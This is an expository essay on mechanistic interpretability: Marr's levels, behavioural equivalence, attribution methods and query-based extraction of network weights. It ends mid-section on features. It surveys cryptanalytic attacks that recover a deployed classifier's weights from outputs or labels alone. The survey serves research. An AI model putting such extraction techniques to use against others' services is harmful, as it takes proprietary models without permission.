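# Why it is hard to recover the algorithm a trained classifier uses

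## What does it mean to explain a classifier at the algorithmic level?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one label for it from a fixed list. Programmers can write a classifier by hand as a set of explicit rules, but most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are long arithmetic formulas. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in the formula over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to tell a Shih Tzu from a Pomeranian, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that method. Language models are also classifiers, since at each step they pick the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a fixed vocabulary.

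The adjustable numbers are mostly weights. A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, defined as ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2, −1 and 0.4 and a bias of −0.5. On the inputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, the total is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 1.3. On the inputs 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is −0.9, so the activation is 0. Without a function like ReLU, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

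The first layer of an image classifier receives pixel values, and the last layer produces one score per label. The classifier picks the label with the highest score. The layers between the first and last are called hidden layers, and one complete run from pixels to scores is called a forward pass. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has over 60 million weights, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*. Nearly all of its computation is multiplication and addition of the kind just shown.

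### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, introduced the usual vocabulary for what is missing, using a supermarket cash register as an example (Marr, 1982).

At the computational level, we describe what the cash register computes and why that is the right thing to compute. It adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither reordering the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the bill, and that returning an item cancels its price. Those constraints define addition without reference to digits or machinery.

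The algorithmic level covers how the numbers are represented and which steps turn the inputs into the output. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. To add five in decimal, one adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. In binary, one carries at two instead of ten and gets 101010. In Roman numerals, one can combine the symbols of XXXVII and V, trade the two Vs for an X and rewrite the result as XLII. All three procedures compute the same function by different steps. The representation also affects what is easy to see. A power of ten is obvious in decimal, and a power of two is obvious in binary. Marr made the general point that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover.

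The implementational level is the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as a cash register made of transistors. Marr also gave the example of an unbeatable tic-tac-toe player built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, matches the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels to an ordinary computer's specification, program and hardware. A trained network has no program in that sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place the weights, the matrix multiplications that use them and the chips that run them all at the implementational level, and observe that researchers know essentially everything about it. The computational level is also fairly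 well understood. The developers of a dog-breed classifier can say that they wanted it to identify breeds, although the function it computes departs from that goal wherever it makes a mistake, and nobody has a formula for "Pomeranian" to compare it with. The gap is at the algorithmic level, because the file of weights doesn't list which features the network uses or how it combines them. The network might measure muzzles, respond to fur texture, or pick up on the cushions that small dogs tend to sit on.

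### What an algorithmic explanation has to contain

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines an algorithm as a set of variables, together with a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. To claim that a network carries out the algorithm, one also needs a map that specifies which part of the network holds each variable and how to translate activations into that variable's values. The intermediate variables in a network are usually called features. Features are properties of the input that the network represents internally and uses, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. The rules that link them are the operations.

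One worked example is a tiny classifier with four inputs, each 0 or 1, grouped into two pairs. A pair matches if its two inputs are equal, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, B2 is the same for the second pair, and the answer is "yes" if B1 equals B2.

The network that Geiger and colleagues wrote for this task has four neurons in its first hidden layer, which compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3). On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, their activations are 1, 0, 0, 0. The map sets B1 to 1 if the first two activations are equal and to 0 otherwise, and it sets B2 the same way from the other two. Here B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. They differ, so the answer is "no". A second hidden layer of four neurons makes this comparison, but the map skips that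 layer because the algorithm has no variable corresponding to it.

The map must also hold when someone intervenes on the network. If someone sets the first two neurons to equal values in the middle of a run, the network's output must change in the same way as the algorithm's does when B1 is set to 1. The neurons group neatly by variable here because the weights were set by hand. In a network trained on the same kind of task, Geiger and colleagues could not find a set of neurons that played the part of a variable, so they had to map variables to weighted combinations of neurons instead.

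A trace of the forward pass easily satisfies all of these demands. Its variables are the activations, its rules are the weighted sums and ReLUs, and each variable maps to the neuron it came from. It predicts every output and remains correct under any intervention. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this a trivial application of Marr's levels, because without further interpretation one can only point at the activations and call them the representations, then point at the forward pass and call it the algorithm.

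The trace has the same form for a network that sorts dogs as for a network of the same design that grades tumours, and only the numbers differ. None of its variables corresponds to anything in a photograph, and it doesn't let us predict what the network will do with a new picture without running the network. Marr illustrated the need for a higher-level description with a bottle of gas, which physicists describe by temperature and pressure rather than by one equation per particle.

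So an explanation should be much shorter than the trace, and its variables should mean something. Shortness alone is not enough, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, because a zip file is smaller than the original but no easier to understand. A short description that gives the right labels may still describe the wrong algorithm, since different algorithms can give the same labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network agree on outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate values that the explanation assigns to each layer closely match that layer's activations. Faithfulness cannot be the only standard, because the trace passes the second test perfectly. An explanation such as "it detects pointed ears" is easy to understand but may well be false.

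It is unclear how much accuracy an explanation should give up for simplicity, but Geiger and colleagues offer a reason to give up some. Suppose a trained network follows the matching algorithm above except on one input, a non-matching pair that produces the internal state normally produced by matching pairs. A slightly more complicated algorithm that included this exception would fit the network exactly, but under that algorithm the network would have made no mistake. We can call the case an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, which fits slightly worse.

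### Access, and two meanings of "black box"

How well an investigator can explain a classifier at the algorithmic level depends partly on what they can access. If they can access only outputs, as when a company offers a model through a web service, they can submit inputs and record labels or scores. With access to activations, they can also see the output of every hidden neuron on each input they try, and sometimes overwrite it. Access to the weights includes both other kinds, because an investigator who has the weights can recompute any activation, change any number and run the network again.

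People use "black box" both for a network whose weights are secret and for one whose weights are visible but that nobody can interpret. Davies and Khakzar use the term in the wider sense, for any model whose operations people cannot work out by inspection, which they say includes all but the simplest networks.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the wider usage mystifies engineered objects. They write that because people designed and built these networks, we know the mechanism, the purpose and the function that the network has to approximate. They add that all computational systems, including pendulums and databases, sometimes behave in ways that nobody can predict. We can accept all of this, but what they list as known belongs to Marr's implementational and computational levels. Someone who knows both may still be unable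 to say whether the dog classifier relies on muzzles or on cushions.

Neuroscientists have imagined the same situation for brains. Love describes a scanner with unlimited resolution that records the state of every neuron at every moment. He argues that the data would not by itself suggest how to teach a child or treat depression, and that the real work would start once the scanner existed. Researchers can already record the state of every unit in an artificial network, and they can also change those states.

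### Marr's levels applied to networks

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who lacks knowledge of the elements that matter for explaining it. Different people need to know different elements, and Zednik sorts these using Marr's levels of analysis. At the computational level, the questions are what the system does (which output state follows each input state) and why (which regularity in the world that mapping tracks). At the algorithmic level, the question is how the system does it, and the answer consists of the intermediate states and the transitions between them. At the implementational level, the question is where in the hardware those states and transitions occur.

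Zednik's running example is a system that scores loan applicants for risk. A bank teller needs to know only what the system does. A regulator who suspects that a foreign birthplace raises the score needs to know why it does it. The developers who have to repair the system need to know how it works. Zednik argues that individual weights rarely explain this, because they interact nonlinearly and it is often impossible to predict whether changing one will transform the system's behaviour or have no visible effect. A better answer would identify the categories that the network has formed. Zednik imagines one that roughly means "foolhardy", which an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme might trigger while seeming ordinary to a bank employee.

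Zednik takes a less hypothetical example from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), whose networks evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One strategy is to work out each bracket as it closes (2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1). Another is to keep a running total from left to right, flipping signs where necessary (5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1). Both give the same answer, but just after the network has read the 3, the bracket strategy would have it store −1 and the running total would have it store 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained small secondary networks to read such values from the hidden activations. The results fitted the running total better, which is evidence about what the network stores but weaker evidence about how it uses what it stores.

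Davies and Khakzar start from the same division and split the algorithmic level into semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. A complete explanation would be a graph with representations as its nodes and operations as its edges. In 2024 they judged that nobody had produced one for a realistic model, because existing attempts used toy models and tasks or intervened in a single layer.

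*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) instead treats the convolutional network, a standard design for processing images, as the algorithmic-level choice, and the efficient use of processors as its implementation. This is sensible for comparing designs, but it cannot distinguish two networks that share a design and differ in their weights. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that deliberately making a network's layout mirror a known algorithm does not guarantee an algorithmic reading of the trained network, because the learned weights also determine what it computes.

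### Whether there is a middle level at all

Marr thought the levels were "coupled, but only loosely". Critics have disputed this for decades, and *Representation biases* (2025) surveys the debate. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) accepts the separation for digital computers but doubts it for brains. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who remarked that Marr's advice is simply wrong for anyone who believes that "the connection is the computation". Maley (2021) argues in *The physicality of representation* that the algorithmic and implementational levels collapse into one in analog systems, so two levels are enough to the extent that brains are analog.

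These arguments are about brains, and part of them does not apply to artificial networks. The same weights give practically the same outputs on any suitable chip, so a network's computation can be described separately from its hardware. Movshon's part is more worrying, because if the connections are the computation, the shortest accurate account of how a network classifies might be the list of its weights, with no level of description between the weights and the task.

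The matching network shows that this is not true of every network, since three rules account for what its 36 weights do. But its makers put those rules there, and whether training produces anything comparable is an empirical question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their field assumes it does. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, meaning networks that do well on inputs that were not in their training data. They offer it as a conjecture and allow that a network may sometimes have memorised its answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics. Such a network would still have a middle description, but it would be long and consist mostly of special cases.

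## What can be learned from inputs and outputs alone?

Exclusive-or is the rule that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two small networks, each with two hidden neurons, compute it as follows:

A(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

B(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| Input | Hidden activations in A | Output of A | Hidden activations in B | Output of B |
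|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A counts: its first neuron adds the inputs, its second measures how far the total exceeds 1, and the output is the total minus twice that excess. Network B instead compares the inputs, using one neuron that is active when the first is larger and another that is active when the second is larger, and its output is the size of the gap. The two networks give identical outputs when every input is zero or one, but on (0.5, 0.5) Network A outputs 1 and Network B outputs 0. That input is as strange for a network meant for zeros and ones as a picture of television static would be for a dog classifier, but strange inputs can rule out algorithms that ordinary ones cannot.

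Inputs and outputs alone cannot rule out every wrong algorithm. For any two real numbers, B outputs the absolute difference |x1 − x2|. A program that sorts the two inputs and then subtracts the smaller from the larger gives the same output for every pair, so no query can distinguish it from B, even though B doesn't sort its inputs.

### Machines and minds with the same behaviour

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and watch its output but cannot open it. The machine has a finite number of states, and the button pressed and the current state determine the next state. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a longer experiment. For example, after a hundred wrong combinations, a working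 combination lock has behaved exactly like a dummy that never opens. Similarly, any finite list of a classifier's answers also fits a network that behaves differently on some input nobody tried.

A long enough experiment identifies the machine, except for the names of its states, if the experimenter already knows a limit on the number of states, that the machine can get from any state to any other, and that no two states are redundant. Two states are redundant if they lead to the same outputs after every possible sequence of presses. No experiment can tell such states apart, so behaviour can at best identify the smallest machine that would produce it, and the actual machine may be larger.

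Moore also proved that in some machines, any given pair of states can be told apart by some experiment, yet no single experiment can determine which state the machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Suppose that pressing 0 sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, while pressing 1 sends states 1 and 2 to the same state. Whichever button an investigator presses first, two of the possible starting states can no longer be told apart. An ordinary image classifier doesn't have this problem because it keeps nothing from one forward pass to the next, so an investigator can always start again.

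Psychologists met a version of the problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store mental images as picture-like arrays or as abstract statements called propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the question, because nobody can test a representation without also assuming something about the processes that use it. Suppose a picture theory has a process T that transforms one internal picture into the next, and a process D that turns the last picture into a response. Let f be a function that translates each picture into propositions, with an inverse f⁻¹ that translates back. A propositional theory can then mimic the picture theory by using

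T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹,

where T\* means "translate back into a picture, apply T, and translate the result into propositions". The mimic goes through a matching sequence of internal states, so it reproduces reaction times as well as answers, provided that its machinery is fast enough to fit each translation into the time of one original step.

Anderson showed that this kind of imitation need not be contrived, using an experiment in which Cooper and Shepard asked people whether tilted letters were normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty cells. A process rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In a propositional model, the letter is a list of line segments with their lengths and angles. Taken literally, T\* would rebuild the grid, rotate it a little and describe it again. But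 a small rotation changes only the orientation angle in the description, so the propositional model can just adjust that angle a little at a time. Anderson thought this model was more plausible than the picture model it imitated.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support such broad conclusions, and that one of its fallacies was assuming that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. The objection is fair. If the list of line segments leaves out stroke thickness, nobody can rebuild the grid from it, and an experiment in which thickness affects people's responses would count against the propositional theory. Anderson's proof covers only rivals that preserve the relevant distinctions, but that class is still large and includes pairs we would normally want to separate, such as Marr's addition in binary and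 in decimal. Anderson was less concerned about such cases, and agreed with people who felt that the distinction between two models almost disappears when their operations match one for one.

Inputs and outputs can still be used to test models, since a wrong prediction refutes a model and every other model that makes the same predictions. Anderson also accepted that physiology could in principle decide between models whose predictions are identical, but he thought neuroscientists were unlikely ever to observe a proposition or an image directly.

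In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. He wanted the stricter standard, strong equivalence, which timing can help to establish. Working out 7 × 1,000 takes far longer than 7 × 10 by repeated addition, but only slightly longer by long multiplication. Errors help too, because forgetting a carry produces a different wrong answer from losing count. Pylyshyn warned that timing can mislead when people act out what they know. Someone who imagines scanning across a map may take longer over longer distances simply because they know that real scanning would.

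Timing gives almost no evidence about the algorithm most image classifiers use, because they perform the same multiplications and additions for every picture, however hard it is to recognise. Their errors are more useful. If both inputs to the exclusive-or networks are 0.7 when they should be 1, A outputs 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, which rounds to the wrong answer, and B outputs 0, which is right. A pattern of such errors would be good evidence that a network counts rather than compares, but it could not distinguish comparing from sorting.

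### Surrogate models and attribution scores

Most tools that explain a classifier from its outputs are designed for a more modest goal than strong equivalence. Attribution methods score each part of an input by its influence on the output. Surrogate models are simpler models fitted to imitate the classifier, either across all inputs or near one input.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), divides a photograph into patches, hides random selections of them, and records how the classifier's score changes. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the versions that resemble the original, and reports the patches with the largest coefficients. To test it, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in front of snow, and LIME highlighted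 the snow. Zeiler and Fergus had earlier used a simpler method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014). They slid a grey square across an image and plotted how far the correct label's score fell at each position.

Methods that use only inputs and outputs could well reveal that a dog-breed classifier relies on cushions, which is enough for many purposes. They don't reveal how the network detects a cushion, or whether it has an internal variable for cushions. Hiding the cushion would lower the score whether the network responds to a soft texture, to a straight edge below the dog, or to several weak cues that it doesn't combine until the last layer.

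SHAP scores can omit a lot of information about a network, as the exclusive-or networks illustrate. SHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the output among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players. The calculation starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. An input's score is its average change over all possible orders. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 1). Switching x1 first moves the output from 0 to 1, and switching x2 then moves it back to 0, so x1 gets a change of +1 and x2 gets −1. In the other order, these values swap. Both inputs therefore score 0, although changing either of them would flip the answer. A and B also receive identical scores,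 because the calculation uses only the four binary input pairs, where the networks agree.

More queries would distinguish A from B, but they would not distinguish B from a network that computes the same function by sorting and subtracting. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued that a good attribution method should give the same scores to any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs, a property they called implementation invariance. This rule is sensible for dividing an output among the inputs, but a method that obeys it cannot detect a difference in algorithm between two networks that compute the same function.

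*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, also proves a limit on what attributions reveal about a model's behaviour. TheRESULT applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP and integrated gradients (proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues) have both properties. For reasonably rich classes of models, someone who sees only such scores may do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in one input would raise the output.

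Network A shows why. Its output is 0.8 at (0.8, 0) and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 at (1.2, 0). With (0, 0) as the baseline, completeness gives x1 a score of 0.8 at both points, since x2 is at its baseline value and scores 0. Yet raising x1 slightly increases the output at the first point and decreases it at the second. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that for a well-defined question, such as how a small change in x1 affects the output, it often works better to query the model near the input.

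A surrogate that imitates the whole classifier has a similar weakness. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that it depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that if COMPAS depends on age in a nonlinear way that the simple model cannot represent, race may have stood in for the part of age's effect that the model missed. Even a surrogate that imitated the classifier perfectly would not be enough to identify its algorithm, as the sorting program shows.

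Surrogates can also be machines like Moore's. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) extracts them from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. It uses Dana Angluin's procedure, which tests whether the network accepts particular strings, builds a finite-state machine that fits the results, and revises the machine whenever a search finds a string on which it and the network disagree. In this paper, the search also examines the network's internal states, so the method uses more than inputs and outputs. Even so, Angluin's procedure is designed to find the smallest machine with the right behaviour, and that machine's states need not match anything in the network. A network that checks whether brackets balance might track the depth with a single number, whereas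 a finite-state machine needs a separate state for each depth.

### Reading weights from the bends in the output

The outputs of a network with ReLU neurons can, however, reveal almost everything about its insides. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that under certain conditions the numerical outputs determine the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the weights and biases of the hidden layers, apart from differences that don't affect the outputs.

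The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU neuron switches on or off when its total input crosses zero. As long as no neuron switches, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so it changes at a steady rate as the input moves in a straight line. When a neuron switches, that rate changes. The graph of the output therefore looks like folded paper, with flat pieces that meet at creases where neurons switch.

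When x2 is 0 and x1 increases from −1, network A's output stays at 0 until x1 reaches 0, rises with slope 1 until x1 reaches 1, and then falls with slope −1. When x2 is 0.5, the slope changes at x1 = −0.5 and x1 = 0.5 instead. The four points where the slope changes lie on two lines, x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, which are where A's two neurons switch. The slope changes by +1 at the first line and by −2 at the second, and these are the output weights if we set the incoming weights to 1.

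A crease does not show on which side the neuron is active. ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) have different slopes, but both bend upwards by the same amount at t = 0. In this example, the active sides can be worked out from the region where x1 + x2 is negative. The output is flat there, and of the four possible choices of side for the two neurons, only the one that leaves both inactive in that region gives a slope of 0. In large networks, finding each neuron's active side is one of the harder parts of the recovery.

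Neurons in later layers also leave creases, but theirs bend. A second-layer neuron receives its inputs through the first layer, so when a first-layer neuron switches, the second-layer neuron's total starts to change at a different rate, and its boundary, the line where that total equals zero, changes direction. Rolnick and Körding proved that, barring coincidences, a neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and nowhere else. If two boundaries cross and one bends, the bent one belongs to the later layer. The size of the bend shows how much the later neuron's total depends on the earlier neuron, which is the weight between them.

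The theorem applies to fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. It assumes that neighbouring flat pieces have different slopes, and that the boundaries of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. It also excludes a set of networks of measure zero, meaning exceptional combinations of weights that a random draw has zero probability of producing. Network B is one of these exceptions because both of its neurons switch on the line x1 = x2, so someone who counts creases finds one line for two neurons. A tiny change to the weights of either neuron would separate the lines. People who write networks by hand can easily produce such coincidences, but it would be surprising for training to produce one exactly.

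Rolnick and Körding experimented on untrained networks with random weights, networks trained on MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image), and networks trained to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. From queries alone, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. The number of queries needed for the first layer was roughly proportional to its number of neurons. They could not recover a small fraction of the second-layer weights.

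These networks were small, with only ten neurons in most layers. The theorem covers any depth, but the demonstrations recovered complete networks of at most two layers. The method fails if the owner adds noise to the outputs. It also does not apply to networks with pooling layers, which many image classifiers use to summarise neighbouring positions in an image. Convolutional layers reuse the same weights at every position, but the method would have to treat each position as a separate neuron, which would take a great deal of work for images of ordinary size.

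### Different weights, same function

The harmless ambiguities come from changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) defines the two standard changes, permutation and scaling. Permutation means reordering the neurons within a hidden layer, together with their weights. Scaling means multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ. Scaling preserves the function because ReLU(λt) = λ·ReLU(t) for positive λ. In network A, we could replace the first neuron with ReLU(3x1 + 3x2) and change its output weight from 1 to 1/3, and every output would stay the same.

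Stock and Gribonval call a network identifiable if permuting its neurons and rescaling its weights can turn it into every other network with the same architecture and function. These operations don't change the algorithm in any interesting way, since the network performs the same steps with different labels and units. But because of them, we can't learn anything from a neuron's position in its layer, and we can't judge whether an activation of 3 is large or small without knowing the weights that come after it.

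Some networks have further ambiguities. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can be anything. Rolnick and Körding describe a less obvious case, in which one neuron is always inactive when a connected neuron in the next layer is active. A slight change in the weight between them then changes no output, so the function does not determine that weight. Cases like this are not vanishingly rare, unlike the coincidence in network B.

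Investigators often know a network's behaviour only on the kind of input it was built for. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions under which this is enough to determine the network's weights up to permutation and scaling. Under these conditions, if two networks of the same design agree throughout a suitable region of inputs, their weights are the same up to permutation and scaling, so they agree on all other inputs too. The exclusive-or networks do not contradict this result, because they agree on four isolated points, which contain no creases. One reason Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give for studying the question is that interpreting a layer's features is more meaningful if quite different weights could not have produced the same function.

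The agreement has to be exact, though. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a series of networks can have outputs that shrink towards zero while their weights grow without limit, however one rescales them. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically but have very different weights. Training a copy until it agrees with the original 99.9% of the time does not guarantee that the copy resembles it internally.

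### When the only output is a label

Cryptographers have since taken up the problem, because extracting weights from queries resembles extracting a secret key from a cipher. Much recent work concerns services that return only a label. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, note that one label out of K carries at most log₂ K bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes. The investigator then sees only the decision boundary, where the label changes, and not the folded surface of the scores. But that boundary also consists of flat pieces, and it can bend where a neuron switches.

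Labels leave more ambiguity than scores do, because multiplying all the final scores by the same positive number, or adding the same quantity to each, doesn't change which is highest. As Biswas and colleagues point out, an output layer fitted to labels therefore reconstructs the classifier without recovering its actual output weights.

The first label-only extraction method, published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, needed time that grew exponentially. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues described a method whose complexity they estimated to be polynomial in the number of neurons and layers, which would make it feasible for much larger networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) showed that this estimate assumes each neuron switches between active and inactive often enough to be observed. In their trained networks, some neurons stayed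 active across very large numbers of queries, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off could grow exponentially with depth.

A neuron that is always active still passes a value to the next layer, unlike one that never switches on, which contributes nothing. Ito and colleagues found that ignoring even one always-active neuron introduces errors that stop the extraction, so they inferred its effect from the following layer. The extracted network gives the same outputs as the original as long as those neurons stay active, but its weights may differ. The evidence is limited as well as the method, because an always-active neuron only computes a weighted sum, which the next layer could absorb into its own weighted sums. The network's outputs therefore don't show that the neuron exists as a separate part.

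Several of the experiments gave investigators more than labels, so their results can overstate what labels alone reveal. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sought each neuron's sign, which specifies the side of its boundary on which the neuron is active. They recovered all 512 signs in a CIFAR-10 classifier (trained on small colour photographs) with eight hidden layers, and all 320 in an MNIST classifier. With the earlier method, an investigator would have had to try up to 2⁵² and 2⁸² combinations of signs respectively to correct the remaining errors. However, Tang and colleagues assumed at each layer that the investigator already had all the previous layers and the unsigned weights of the current one. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they also calculated the directions of the decision boundary from the true weights instead of measuring them with queries. The MNIST experiment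 did use real label queries, about 440 million in total.

Biswas and colleagues examined the public code for the 2025 method and listed six operations that use information a label-only investigator would not have, including exact gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers. One of the six uses the gap between the two highest scores. Without it, the program recovered the weights of only 24 of the 256 neurons in the smallest ReLU network, down from 142. They kept the other five operations in their own experiments, which they therefore describe as assisted extraction. They also note that the code contains label-based substitutes for some of these steps, so the drop doesn't prove that the extra information is necessary.

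Biswas and colleagues' results also show that high agreement is weak evidence that the weights are right. On the two smallest synthetic networks, the reconstructions gave the same label as the original on 98.9% to 99.92% of new inputs. When they withheld the true weights from the search for signs, the signs became less accurate, but final agreement stayed high because later training compensated for neurons that were active on the wrong side. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, agreement reached only 56.40% and 58.29%, even with access to the true weights.

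### A single transformer block

Language models use transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains attention, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector of numbers separately. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, extracted a complete block from queries without reading gradients, activations or weights. The largest block had over a million parameters, and the extraction took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter. Fewer than one query per parameter is possible because each query returns a vector of 256 numbers. The reconstruction's outputs differed from the original's by a few parts in 10¹⁵ at the highest numerical precision, and by less than 1% at the lowest, a format with only two or three significant digits.

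The investigator can only query the block, but has more access than a commercial language model gives. The investigator knows the block's type and dimensions, can submit any vectors within a size limit instead of actual words, and receives the full numerical output for the last token. A commercial language model accepts tokens, passes them through dozens of blocks, and returns tokens or probabilities. The experiments also used synthetic blocks rather than blocks from a working language model. Zheng and colleagues describe concurrent work from November 2026 by Lin and colleagues, who extracted small synthetic transformers with several layers, but had access to the final vectors for every token and used very high-precision arithmetic.

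Transformers have a further symmetry. An attention head decides how strongly one token should draw on another by multiplying their vectors by two matrices, the query matrix Q and the key matrix K, and only the product QKᵀ affects the result. If Q and K were single numbers, 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 would be indistinguishable. Similarly, multiplying Q by any invertible matrix has no effect if K is adjusted to cancel the change. Zheng and colleagues therefore recovered the products and did not try to recover the separate matrices. This symmetry matters more for interpretation than the scaling of neurons, because scaling changes only the units of each neuron's activation, whereas here the numbers in a query vector can mix with one another in almost any way while the block computes the same function.

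Queries can thus sometimes yield a network's weights, if the investigator knows what type of network it is. For network A, the weights would be nearly enough to identify the algorithm, because anyone can read "add the inputs, then subtract twice the excess over 1" from six weights and two biases. The algorithm is harder to read from the weights of a larger network, and several explanations can fit even a small network trained on exclusive-or when all its weights are known. Rolnick and Körding's method also worked on networks with random weights, which classify nothing, and on networks that had memorised arbitrary labels, where there was no rule to learn. An investigator can recover such weights almost perfectly without knowing what the network represents.

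## What is a feature, and might a network have none?

Suppose a dog-breed classifier responds differently to pointed ears and floppy ears. Researchers would probably say that it has an ear-shape feature, but they could mean several things by this. The classifier might have the feature by one definition but not another. Some definitions are geometric. If a layer has n neurons, its activations on a picture are n numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts neuron 5 to one part neuron 9.

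| Definition of a feature | Evidence for an ear-shape feature | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A human concept found in the activations | A second program can predict ear shape from the activations | The network may never use this information |
| A single neuron | One neuron is active for pointed ears and little else | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| A direction in activation space | A weighted sum of neurons tracks ear shape, and changing it changes the output | Some quantities lie along curves |
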